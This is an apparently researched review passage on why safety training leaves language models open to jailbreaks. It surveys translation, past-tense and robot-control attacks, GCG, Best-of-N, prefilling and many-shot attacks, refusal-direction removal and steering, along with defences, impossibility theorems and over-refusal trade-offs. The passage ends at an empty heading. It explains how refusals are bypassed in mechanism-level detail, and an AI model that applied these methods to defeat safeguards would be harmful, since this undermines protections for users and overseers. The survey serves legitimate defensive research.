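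Harmful requests in Zulu alone succeeded 53% of the time, but those in Guarani succeeded only 16% of the time, largely because about two thirds of GPT-4's answers to the Guarani requests were neither harmful nor refusals. The dangerous languages are those in which a model can give useful answers but doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. A model that gets better at Guarani could therefore become less safe in it.

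The models in both studies are old, and some newer ones do much better. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested current open models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. For Olmo-3.1 32B, attack success rose from 0% on the original English requests to an average of 13.7% after translation. Qwen3.5 27B stayed below 1% in both, and Llama-3.3 70B was attacked successfully more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). English results are therefore a poor guide to results in other languages, which can be better or worse.

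The newest failure of this kind involves robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven frontier models on short, ordinary instructions that would cause harm in the scene at hand, such as putting a can on a burner when the can holds compressed air. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they commanded the gripper's position.

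Some of this drop occurs because models don't recognise hazardous objects in what they see, so Sun and colleagues told the simulated robot's model what the objects were. Given the same list of objects, models asked only to write a plan for the robot refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples, but models that controlled the robot never refused it. On the real robot, none of the 174 runs that went ahead with the burner task mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, so the models probably never made the inference that would have led them to refuse. More training text about refusing wouldn't necessarily teach them to make it.

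GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example. It refused to stab a baby doll in every text sample, but tried to stab it in every simulated trial with the same object list. A doll can't be hurt, and each task had only one wording, so the result is better evidence that behaviour changes with the setting than that the model is dangerous. The simulated trials also involve more than ordinary language, because the model's hidden states depend on camera images and robot commands as well as the instruction.

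### Adding the missing text

The obvious remedy is to add the kind of request that gets past the model's refusals to its training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. With a training mix of 5% refusals and 95% ordinary conversations, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, the model refused only 6% of the borderline requests, but the attacks still succeeded 24% of the time. The fix carried over to new requests, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it only in the present and past tenses, so it may not extend to other rewordings.

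Translation needs more work because many languages have little safety data, and a well-trained model often refuses to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid these refusals by using templates. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with a labelled blank, such as "illicit substance", and translates the rest, which is now innocuous. It then fills the blank in the target language. With three templates per language and up to five fillings per template, one English request can produce 15 variants in each language. Filling the same blank with something harmless gives a matching request that the model should answer.

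This produced about 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on them improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal in multilingual tests. But a type of harm missing from the original 2,500 requests will probably be missing in all 44 languages. They address part of this by filling some blanks with local groups, events and institutions. On average, these localised requests succeeded less often than plain translations against most of the models tested, but they exposed some failures that the translations missed.

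Other work suggests that safety training needs examples in each language it is meant to protect. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety data in languages with a lot of text didn't reliably protect other languages unless training also included examples in them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested ten languages, only four of which were in its training set. Existing methods mostly helped languages that had plenty of text or appeared in training, and left Swahili and Javanese poorly protected. The paper's own method also helped unseen languages, so examples in a language aren't always necessary. Larger models may also be easier to make safe across languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which trained on refusals in 12 European languages, reports strong safety for a 70-billion-parameter Llama but continuing problems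 in smaller models.

In automated red teaming, one model searches for prompts that make another behave unsafely, so developers don't have to guess which text is missing from training. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) generated 1,500 such prompts for Llama-2 7B Chat. Training on them made the model more robust, including to other kinds of attacks, with a 0.5% drop in helpfulness. A fixed set of attacks soon stops exposing new weaknesses, so later projects train the attacker and the defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports 17.33% better safety robustness with this method than with training against a fixed attacker.

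OpenAI has taken the idea furthest. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The company used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, where text in a web page or email is meant to take over a model doing a task for someone else. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many different defenders made its attacks more varied, which matters here because a narrow range of attacks makes for narrow training text.

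To test how far the protection extended, Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training: the strongest half of a set of attacks, one dataset from each domain, and the whole domain of agentic coding. The model withstood between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In a separate test with new attacks on a familiar kind of task, it withstood more than 96%. The protection therefore generalised, but unevenly. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to refuse on the robot doesn't contradict this, because the harmful instruction there came from the user, not from injected text.

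### Refusals that begin mid-answer

Developers can also widen the range of answers in the training text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few words of an answer. Llama-2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had no safety training, start with "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%, so a few opening words account for much of what safety training achieves.

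The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The whole answer now has a probability of 0.0009, which looks safe. But an attacker who supplies the first token gets the rest with probability 0.9.

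Qi and colleagues therefore trained on answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal $r$. The loss for these examples is $-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer. Half the time $k$ is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Training on only 256 such examples, plus ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour, cut the success rate of attacks that supply five harmful tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%.

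Protection was weaker against GCG, which appends an optimised string to the request. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. GCG usually works by making a compliant opening more likely, so deeper refusals help, but the training had not changed the range of requests. This fits the DeepRefusal experiments, where training on harmful openings stopped most GCG attacks only when combined with removing the refusal direction.

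The training examples are answers that give the first step of a dangerous procedure and then apologise. People don't write such answers, and a safety-trained model rarely produces them. Widening the training text can therefore mean adding text that nobody would naturally write, which departs from the idea that training needs to cover natural language.

### Two sources of error

All these additions depend on someone noticing a gap, or on a search finding one. Hu and colleagues try to sample the missing requests systematically. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts from the quantity that a developer would ideally minimise:

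$$R_{pop}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the true distribution of prompts and answers in natural language, though Hu and colleagues restrict it to harmful answers for this purpose. $R_{pop}$ is the loss under the worst disturbance, averaged over $q$. Nobody can compute this average, so developers average over a finite dataset instead.

Both of the errors described earlier let attacks succeed. A past-tense request usually works because the dataset lacks such prompts. An optimised string that breaks one particular model works more because the search for $\delta$ missed the worst disturbance than because prompts were missing. Training on disturbed embeddings addresses the missed disturbances, and DAT also addresses the missing prompts.

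### Finding prompts that fit an answer

DAT starts with harmful answers and looks for prompts that could have led to them. Hu and colleagues do this with LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text. They fix the harmful answer $y$, leave the prompt blank, and have the model fill it in. Repeating this gives many prompts $x$ for the same answer. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this task because it writes from left to right and learns which answers follow a prompt.

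For each harmful behaviour in the HarmBench training set, they sampled 1,000 prompts, ran them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 whose answers a grader scored as most harmful, for a total of 1,600 prompts. Prompts sampled this way from attacks on Llama-3 8B also worked on other models much more often than GCG's strings did, which suggests they depend less on the quirks of a single model. They were also more varied, with an average cosine similarity of 0.178 between prompts, the lowest of the methods compared.

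The combined loss applies disturbed embeddings to the sampled prompts:

$$L_{DAT} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_{harm},\; x \sim p_{diff}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L_{adv}(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda L_{KL}$$

$D_{harm}$ is the set of harmful answers, and $p_{diff}$ is the diffusion model's distribution. $L_{adv}$ is the simple refusal loss given earlier, the log-probability of the harmful answer minus that of the refusal, with the disturbance included. $L_{KL}$ is the usual divergence penalty on harmless conversations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If a disturbed prompt gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.3 and the refusal 0.1, then $L_{adv} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If training changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.5, $L_{adv}$ falls to $\ln 0.02 \approx -3.9$.

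Like circuit breaking, DAT starts from harmful outputs, so it needs examples of each kind of harm. But it doesn't rely on the output largely determining the hidden states, because it generates varied prompts for each output.

### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that the ideal loss can't be far from the loss on the diffusion model's prompts, $R_{diff}$, if the diffusion model is accurate:

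$$|R_{pop}(\theta) - R_{diff}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the diffusion model's error, not a perturbation budget. It is the total variation distance between the distributions of true and sampled prompts for a harmful answer, averaged over answers. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of the same set of prompts under the two distributions. The loss must always lie between $-M$ and $M$.

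With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two losses differ by at most $2 \times 1 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. For example, suppose that 5% of real harmful prompts are in the past tense and the diffusion model never produces any, but is otherwise accurate. A trained model might have a loss of $-1$ on every prompt it was trained for and $+1$ on every past-tense prompt. Its loss on the sampled prompts is then $-1$, and its true loss is $0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 1 = -0.9$, a gap of exactly 0.1.

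So a model can satisfy the bound and still fail on every past-tense request. The bound applies to an average over prompts as people naturally write them, but an attacker picks the prompts that work. A small $\varepsilon$ limits how common the missed requests are, which is useful for estimating accidental harm but much less useful against someone searching for those requests.

The assumption of a bounded loss is also doubtful. $L_{adv}$ contains logarithms of probabilities, which can be very large negative numbers. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.1, the answer's log probability is about $-230$. With $M = 230$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound is 23, which is too loose to be of much use for a loss that usually changes by a few units.

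Hu and colleagues note that developers can enforce a bound on the loss by clipping it, which means replacing any value above $M$ with $M$. In their experiments, however, they removed the loss thresholds of the earlier embedding method because this improved robustness. They also set the radius of the disturbance to infinity, so that only the number of search steps limited it. Clipping would also prevent the optimiser from correcting the worst failures, because a prompt whose loss exceeds $M$ no longer gives it any direction in which to improve.

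The training differs from the theorem in other ways too. The theorem assumes unfiltered prompts from the diffusion model, but DAT keeps only the most harmful 16 of every 1,000. It also assumes that harmful answers occur as often as they do in natural language, but DAT takes them from a fixed benchmark. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because measuring it would require the true distribution. The bound explains why a better generator should help, but it doesn't certify any of the trained models.

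### Which parts of DAT matter

The experiments give better support. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with different numbers of sampled prompts per behaviour, then tested it with inpainting, an attack that uses diffusion-generated prompts. The attack succeeded 54% of the time with one prompt per behaviour and 22% with 16. Throughout, the model answered around 40% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

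The number of prompts alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, and adjusted for equal helpfulness, inpainting succeeded 61% of the time. A single effective prompt worked better than 16 ineffective ones. They conclude that training prompts have to be likely triggers of harmful answers in natural language. But their filter selects prompts by how the target model responds, so it also picks the ones that are hardest for that model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether naturalness or difficulty made the difference.

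They also trained on the diffusion prompts without disturbing the embeddings. Inpainting then succeeded 23% of the time, slightly less than the 32% for full DAT. But Best-of-N, which tries many random changes to spelling, capitals and word order, succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 0% for full DAT. When they only disturbed the embeddings, Best-of-N never succeeded, but inpainting succeeded 88% of the time. This is good evidence that, at least in this model, the two sources of error are distinct and fixing one leaves the other largely in place.

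It is weaker evidence that DAT covers ordinary language. The inpainting test uses prompts generated the same way as DAT's training data, so it favours DAT, even though the harmful behaviours come from a different benchmark. Past-tense and translated requests motivated the method, but neither was among the five attacks in its evaluation. DAT did far better than earlier methods when any successful attack counted as a failure, but most of that advantage came from the inpainting test.

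### Varying how refusals begin

Developers can also vary the wording of the refusals themselves. Labunets studied how repetitive openings concentrate refusal in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient at the last layer is

$$g = -w_r + Wp$$

where $w_r$ is the output layer's vector for the refusal's first token $r$, and $Wp$ is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal in the dataset begins with "I", every example contributes the same $-w_r$, and training pushes the hidden states for all harmful requests in much the same direction.

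Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if all the rows lie along one direction and 3 if three directions matter equally. For the table of first tokens in a refusal dataset, it equals the number of examples divided by the count of the most common first token. For 80 refusals, the stable rank is 1 if all of them begin with "I", 2 if only 40 do, and 16 if they use 16 different first tokens five times each.

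In a controlled test, Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answers and trained it to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Training stopped once the model refused about 60% of the time. With more first words, the stable rank of the refusal states rose in the middle and later layers, and removing the refusal direction caused a smaller drop in refusals.

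If this holds in larger models, the defence would take very little work, since a developer only has to reword the refusals. The evidence so far comes from one model with a billion parameters and a small artificial dataset. Labunets also tested only the removal of a single direction. Spreading refusal over more directions should weaken that attack, but an attacker could remove several, and Wollschläger and colleagues have already shown how to find them. Labunets doesn't expect varied openings to be a complete defence.

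### Requests that never receive a refusal

A dataset can also have gaps that its developers didn't intend. Many pipelines ask the target model to write its own refusals, because training on answers in its own style disturbs its other behaviour less. A classifier then discards any answers that aren't refusals, which can leave some requests without a refusal to train on. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Even when instructed to refuse, the model produced no accepted refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 harmful requests, or 19.88%.

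When the model complies or wavers even after being told to refuse a request, a standard pipeline drops that request. Because the model failed to refuse them, these may well be the requests that most need a refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues retried them with progressively stronger instructions, which left only 79 requests, or 0.20%, without a refusal. An alternative that takes less compute is to attach a general refusal that the model wrote for another request.

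The paper doesn't claim that filling the gap produced a better model than leaving it. Training on the completed data raised refusal of manipulative political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but training on the incomplete data also raised it substantially. Training on the completed data also made the model refuse far too often. For example, it refused 74% of a set of safe requests, up from 2% before training.

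To reduce refusals of harmless requests, López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of requests on the same political subject, one asking for propaganda and the other for information, and added the harmless ones to the training data. In a separate comparison using the original single-attempt refusals, this cut refusals of harmless requests in new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

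## The case that no training can cover everything

Training on a wider range of text closed some gaps but left others, as did every method that works on hidden states. Sceptics expect gaps to remain however much developers train. They can cite a theorem about prompts, a result on how much data is needed for robustness, and a long record of broken defences.

### A prompt for any behaviour that remains possible

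Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. They score each sentence from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good) and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. But a prompt $s$ changes the weights, and the odds of the ill-behaved component become

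$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose a sentence written by $P_-$ is typically $e^\beta$ times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. Each such sentence in the prompt then multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$. Wolf and colleagues show that there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The number $\gamma$ is negative, and the ill-behaved component's expected score never rises above it. In this formula $\epsilon$ is a margin of error, not a perturbation budget.

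If $\alpha = 2 \times 10^{-9}$, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $(20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 \approx 4.7$, so five sentences are enough. Wolf and colleagues estimated ranges for Llama models that include these values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add about one.

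They tested this on Llama-2 13B Chat by fine-tuning a copy to be disagreeable, then prompting the original model with the copy's sentences. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, as they had predicted, and a default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism, but a disagreeable tone is very different from instructions for a weapon, and the experiment didn't test refusal of harmful requests.

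The estimated $\beta$ was also about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

### Assumptions that a real model may not meet

The assumption that $\alpha$ is above zero looks safe, because a standard language model gives every token some probability, so no text is strictly impossible. *Mission Impossible* (2024), another statistical argument, makes a similar assumption that safety training doesn't eliminate the harmful content learned in pretraining. Filtering that content out of the pretraining data could make the paper's assumption false for some kinds of harm.

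But besides a non-zero probability, the theorem requires the ill-behaved component to stay bad after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the well-behaved one however long the text becomes. In the extreme case where $P_-$ never writes a good sentence, the whole model must give endless bad text a probability of at least $\alpha$. If a model has at least a 10% chance of recovering after each bad sentence, the probability of $n$ bad sentences in a row is at most $0.9^n$, which drops below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ after about 190 sentences and keeps falling toward zero. No fixed $\alpha$ fits this model, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Qi and colleagues trained models on refusals that begin mid-answer, which aims at this kind of recovery but doesn't guarantee a minimum chance of it after every possible text.

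The theorem also assumes that only the prompt changes after training. The conclusion can change if the developer can steer hidden states while the model runs. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) reports that steering can guarantee good behaviour under the conditions of its framework. Alignment rises in proportion to the length of the steering vector, while the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of that length, which favours small vectors.

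Real models that refuse harmful requests differ greatly in how much probability they still give to harmful responses. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, built a tree of each model's likely continuations, had a grader label the ends of the branches, and added up the probability of the harmful ones. They tested four open models on 100 harmful requests. Every model refused every request when it always chose the most probable next token, but the harmful branches had a total probability of 0.4% in two Qwen2.5 models and 21.1% in Mistral 7B.

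With the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates, however, the figure rose to about 91% for both Qwen models and 78% for Mistral. The Qwen models had looked safest on the plain request but became the most vulnerable. This fits Wolf's formula, in which the starting probability matters much less than how strongly a prompt can shift it.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, argue from the structure of the network instead. They look for small changes to the input embeddings that affect whether the model refuses but not whether it interprets the request as harmful. Suppose the refusal signal changes fastest along $(3, 4)$, and only movement along the first axis affects the interpretation. An attacker can then weaken refusal by moving along the second axis, and the model will still understand the request.

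To remove every such direction, a developer would have to make refusal depend on harmful meaning alone. Chen and colleagues show that the attention and MLP layers would then have to offset effects from other parts of the network, such as normalisation, while still supporting ordinary answers. Under their assumptions, this leads to a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The argument concerns small continuous changes, so it doesn't prove that an attacker can find text that moves the embeddings far enough in the right direction.

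### Robustness can need more data

A classifier has good ordinary accuracy if it is right about typical inputs, and good robust accuracy if it is still right after an adversary slightly changes each one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that good robust accuracy can require far more training examples than good ordinary accuracy.

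"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" studies inputs with $d$ features from two classes with opposite averages, plus random noise. In the case it analyses, one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs. If an adversary can shift every feature by up to $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. With many fewer, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing against that adversary, regardless of its computing power.

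Suppose each input has 10,000 features, each averaging $+1$ or $-1$, with noise of standard deviation 5. A simple classifier stores one example as its weights, multiplies a new input by them feature by feature, and adds up the products. If the new input belongs to the same class, the total is about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. An adversary then shifts every feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the total. This lowers it by about 10,200, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. Noise in the weights mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but the adversary can exploit all of it at once. Averaging four examples halves that noise and cuts the reduction to about 5,400, so the classifier is nearly always right even under attack.

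This limit concerns the amount of data, and enough examples do give robustness in the same model. For $d = 4{,}096$, the width of Llama-2 7B's hidden states, $\sqrt{d}$ is only 64. If the result carried over to language models, which shouldn't be assumed, robustness would take a lot of data but would still be possible.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second case in which every feature is $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust accuracy. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later work, also describes the gap as dependent on the distribution and reviews techniques for closing it. Text is made of discrete tokens too, but rounding helps little there because an attacker replaces whole tokens.

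Researchers have had years to try adding data for images. They usually test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under attack, the best published at the time. Their network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, so the problem was generalising to new images.

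In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on attacked images by training on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. They predict that this accuracy will level off near 90%. People also seem to level off there, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance with these methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time.

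Progress has been slow since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on the public leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

These figures don't transfer directly to language models, whose attackers can rewrite an entire request. But they show that even an enormous increase in data hasn't solved a much narrower and better-defined problem. The closest result for refusal is more encouraging, since Hu and colleagues more than halved the success rate of similar attacks by training on more sampled prompts per behaviour.

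### The record of broken defences

Defences that looked strong have often failed once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, counted over 50 defences that researchers had bypassed in earlier work on adversarial robustness. They doubted that outsiders would test language-model defences as thoroughly, because the models are expensive to run and the automatic attacks are weak. Eight months later, a team that included people at three of the largest developers reported the 12 broken defences. This record doesn't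 prove that the next defence will fail, but it is a good reason to distrust low attack success rates when nobody adapted the attacks to the defence.

### Rarer failures and costlier attacks

A defence that sometimes fails can still be worth having. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives its attackers large computing resources and explicitly leaves aside how hard each defence was to break. It argues that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a security claim, but most people who might misuse a chatbot don't have that much computing power.

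Lower success rates matter more when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose a company closes an account after 5% of failed attacks. An attacker who succeeds half the time on each attempt has a 95% chance of getting a harmful answer before losing the account:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.05 - 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95$$

If training lowers the success rate per attempt to 1%, the same calculation gives 17%. The model would still fail sometimes, but most attackers would lose their accounts before they succeeded. The benefit shrinks if attackers can easily open new accounts, and it disappears if they can run the model on their own computers. Attackers can also share a prompt that works, so that only the first of them has to find it.

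Wolf and colleagues see a similar "silver lining" in their theorem, because it takes longer prompts to make better-aligned models misbehave, so limiting prompt length could protect them. But under their formula, the required length grows so slowly with alignment that this is a weak defence. The limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make the model nearly useless for ordinary work.

### Filters and monitors

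Training also doesn't have to stop every attack by itself. Schwinn and colleagues note that an attacker on a real service may have to get past a prompt filter, an output detector and monitoring of user behaviour, as well as the model's own refusals. They consider recent results for input and output classifiers strong. Image classifiers never had an equivalent, because a detector can check a long answer for harmful meaning, but a single label such as "horse" gives it almost no information to use.

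If the model, the prompt filter and the output detector each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get past all three, but real failures are unlikely to be independent. A disguise that makes a request look harmless to the model may also get past a filter trained on similar text, in which case the filter adds little protection.

Sceptics also have a theoretical argument. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts and outputs faces serious computational barriers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) explains the general idea behind such results. A powerful model may be able to recover a harmful meaning from text that looks harmless to a filter that has less computing power or lacks a secret key.

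Dutt and colleagues also put several kinds of filter around current models and gave the filters more and more queries. Harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero. They identified harm mainly by keywords, which can flag harmless answers, so some of the remaining harm may be measurement error.

The impossibility result concerns the worst case, so a filter that misses cleverly encrypted requests may still catch most of what people send. The result gives developers a reason to keep training the model itself, because if a filter can't interpret everything the model can, the model has to do some of the screening. Probes that read hidden states might also help, since they can use information the model has already computed.

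### Smaller claims that researchers can check

Schwinn and colleagues conclude from the failed defences that researchers should test narrow, measurable claims as well as whether a model is safe in general. Graders often disagree about what counts as harmful, so one proposal is to study a single kind of harm that is easy to detect, such as the use of slurs.

Researchers can also train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. They then know that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find it is too weak. When an attack fails in an ordinary jailbreak test, they can't tell whether the attack is too weak or the model is robust.

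Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that narrow tests could distract from real threats. The automatic attacks of the time had missed models' vulnerability to past-tense and polite requests, which people found by hand.

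## Whether states that no prompt produces matter for safety

Researchers who switch off refusal by editing a model's hidden states, a technique called steering, often present this as evidence that safety training is fragile. Most chatbot users can only send text, so the finding matters less for them if no text leads to the same states. In April 2026, Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt produces. They concluded that steering a model into bad behaviour doesn't imply that a prompt could do the same. However, their proof is about exact matches, and an attacker doesn't need to match a steered state exactly to get the same behaviour.

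### Why a steered state matches no prompt

All prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they reach only scattered points in representation space. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different points. Mishra and colleagues extended that proof to compare one prompt's steered state with another prompt's natural state.

A toy model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how the proof works. Suppose prompt a produces the state $\theta$ and prompt b produces $\theta^2$. Steering adds $v$ to the state of a, and the result matches b only if

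$$\theta + v = \theta^2$$

Only one $v$ satisfies this for each weight, so the matching pairs $(\theta, v)$ form a curve in a plane. If we draw both numbers at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that they match is zero. A real transformer has billions of weights, but its states depend on them smoothly enough that, for any given pair of prompts, the matching combinations also have probability zero, provided that at least one combination gives no match. Adding up these zero probabilities over all pairs of prompts still gives zero.

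In practice, steering vectors aren't random. The refusal direction, for example, is the difference between two averages of the model's own states, so it also depends on the weights. If the toy vector were $v = 2\theta$, the states would match only at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 3$, where $3\theta = \theta^2$. They would match at every weight only if $v$ always equalled $\theta^2 - \theta$, as it does when one average contains only prompt b and the other only prompt a.

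Mishra and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that each average covers at least two prompts, that the prompts differ in length, and that no position holds the same token in all of them. The last assumption doesn't literally hold for refusal directions, because researchers compute these at the closing tokens of a chat template that all the prompts share. A different version of the proof could probably avoid this assumption.

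A further theorem shows that even if someone deliberately chooses a vector to match another prompt's state at one token, the two states almost surely differ again at the next token.

These proofs describe an idealised model that stores numbers with unlimited precision. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the guarantee that training keeps states distinct doesn't cover common practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision updates. Tests on real models have agreed with the theory so far. Nikolaou and colleagues made about 5 billion comparisons between prompts and never found two with the same final-token state.

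### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models: Llama-3.2 1B, Gemma-3 1B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They steered each model with one vector that suppresses refusal and another that produces an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each.

Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, keeps that token, and repeats the process at each later position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 2.56 million trials, whereas trying every prompt would take $128{,}000^{20}$.

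SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural states in all three models. With steered states, it failed at the first token every time. This failure is weaker evidence than it seems that no prompt produces the steered states. A model processes tokens from left to right, so the state at the first position depends only on the token there. That position therefore has at most one natural state for each token in the vocabulary, and a steered state would be very unlikely to match any of them. A search at the end of the request would be a harder test, because many more prompts could produce a match there.

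When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they usually got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. The model then responded to this prompt as it normally would. Steering had moved the states away from those of the original prompt without bringing them closer to the alternatives that SipIt tried. But SipIt searches only prompts of the same length and changes one token at a time, so it could miss a very different prompt whose states are closer.

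They therefore also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, a known attack called many-shot jailbreaking. With 32 to 64 examples, this often overcame Llama's refusals. But Llama's states moved further from the steered ones as they added examples, and in the other models the distance rose only slightly. They concluded that steering and many-shot jailbreaking achieve a similar result by different means.

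Total distance can be misleading. Suppose refusal depends only on the first coordinate, and a harmful request produces the state $(4, 0)$. Steering moves it to $(0, 0)$, while a long prompt moves it to $(0, 6)$. Both changes remove refusal, yet the long prompt's state is 6 away from the steered state, while the original state was only 4 away. A long prompt changes much besides refusal, so it could move states away from the steered ones even if both attacks suppressed refusal in the same way. Measuring distance along the refusal direction alone would have been more informative, especially since Yu and colleagues found that successful text attacks tend to push states away from refusal.

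In another test, Llama copied a harmful steered answer word for word when told to, but its hidden states still differed from the steered ones. This agrees with what Bullwinkel and colleagues found in multi-turn conversations.

### A model that resists text but not steering

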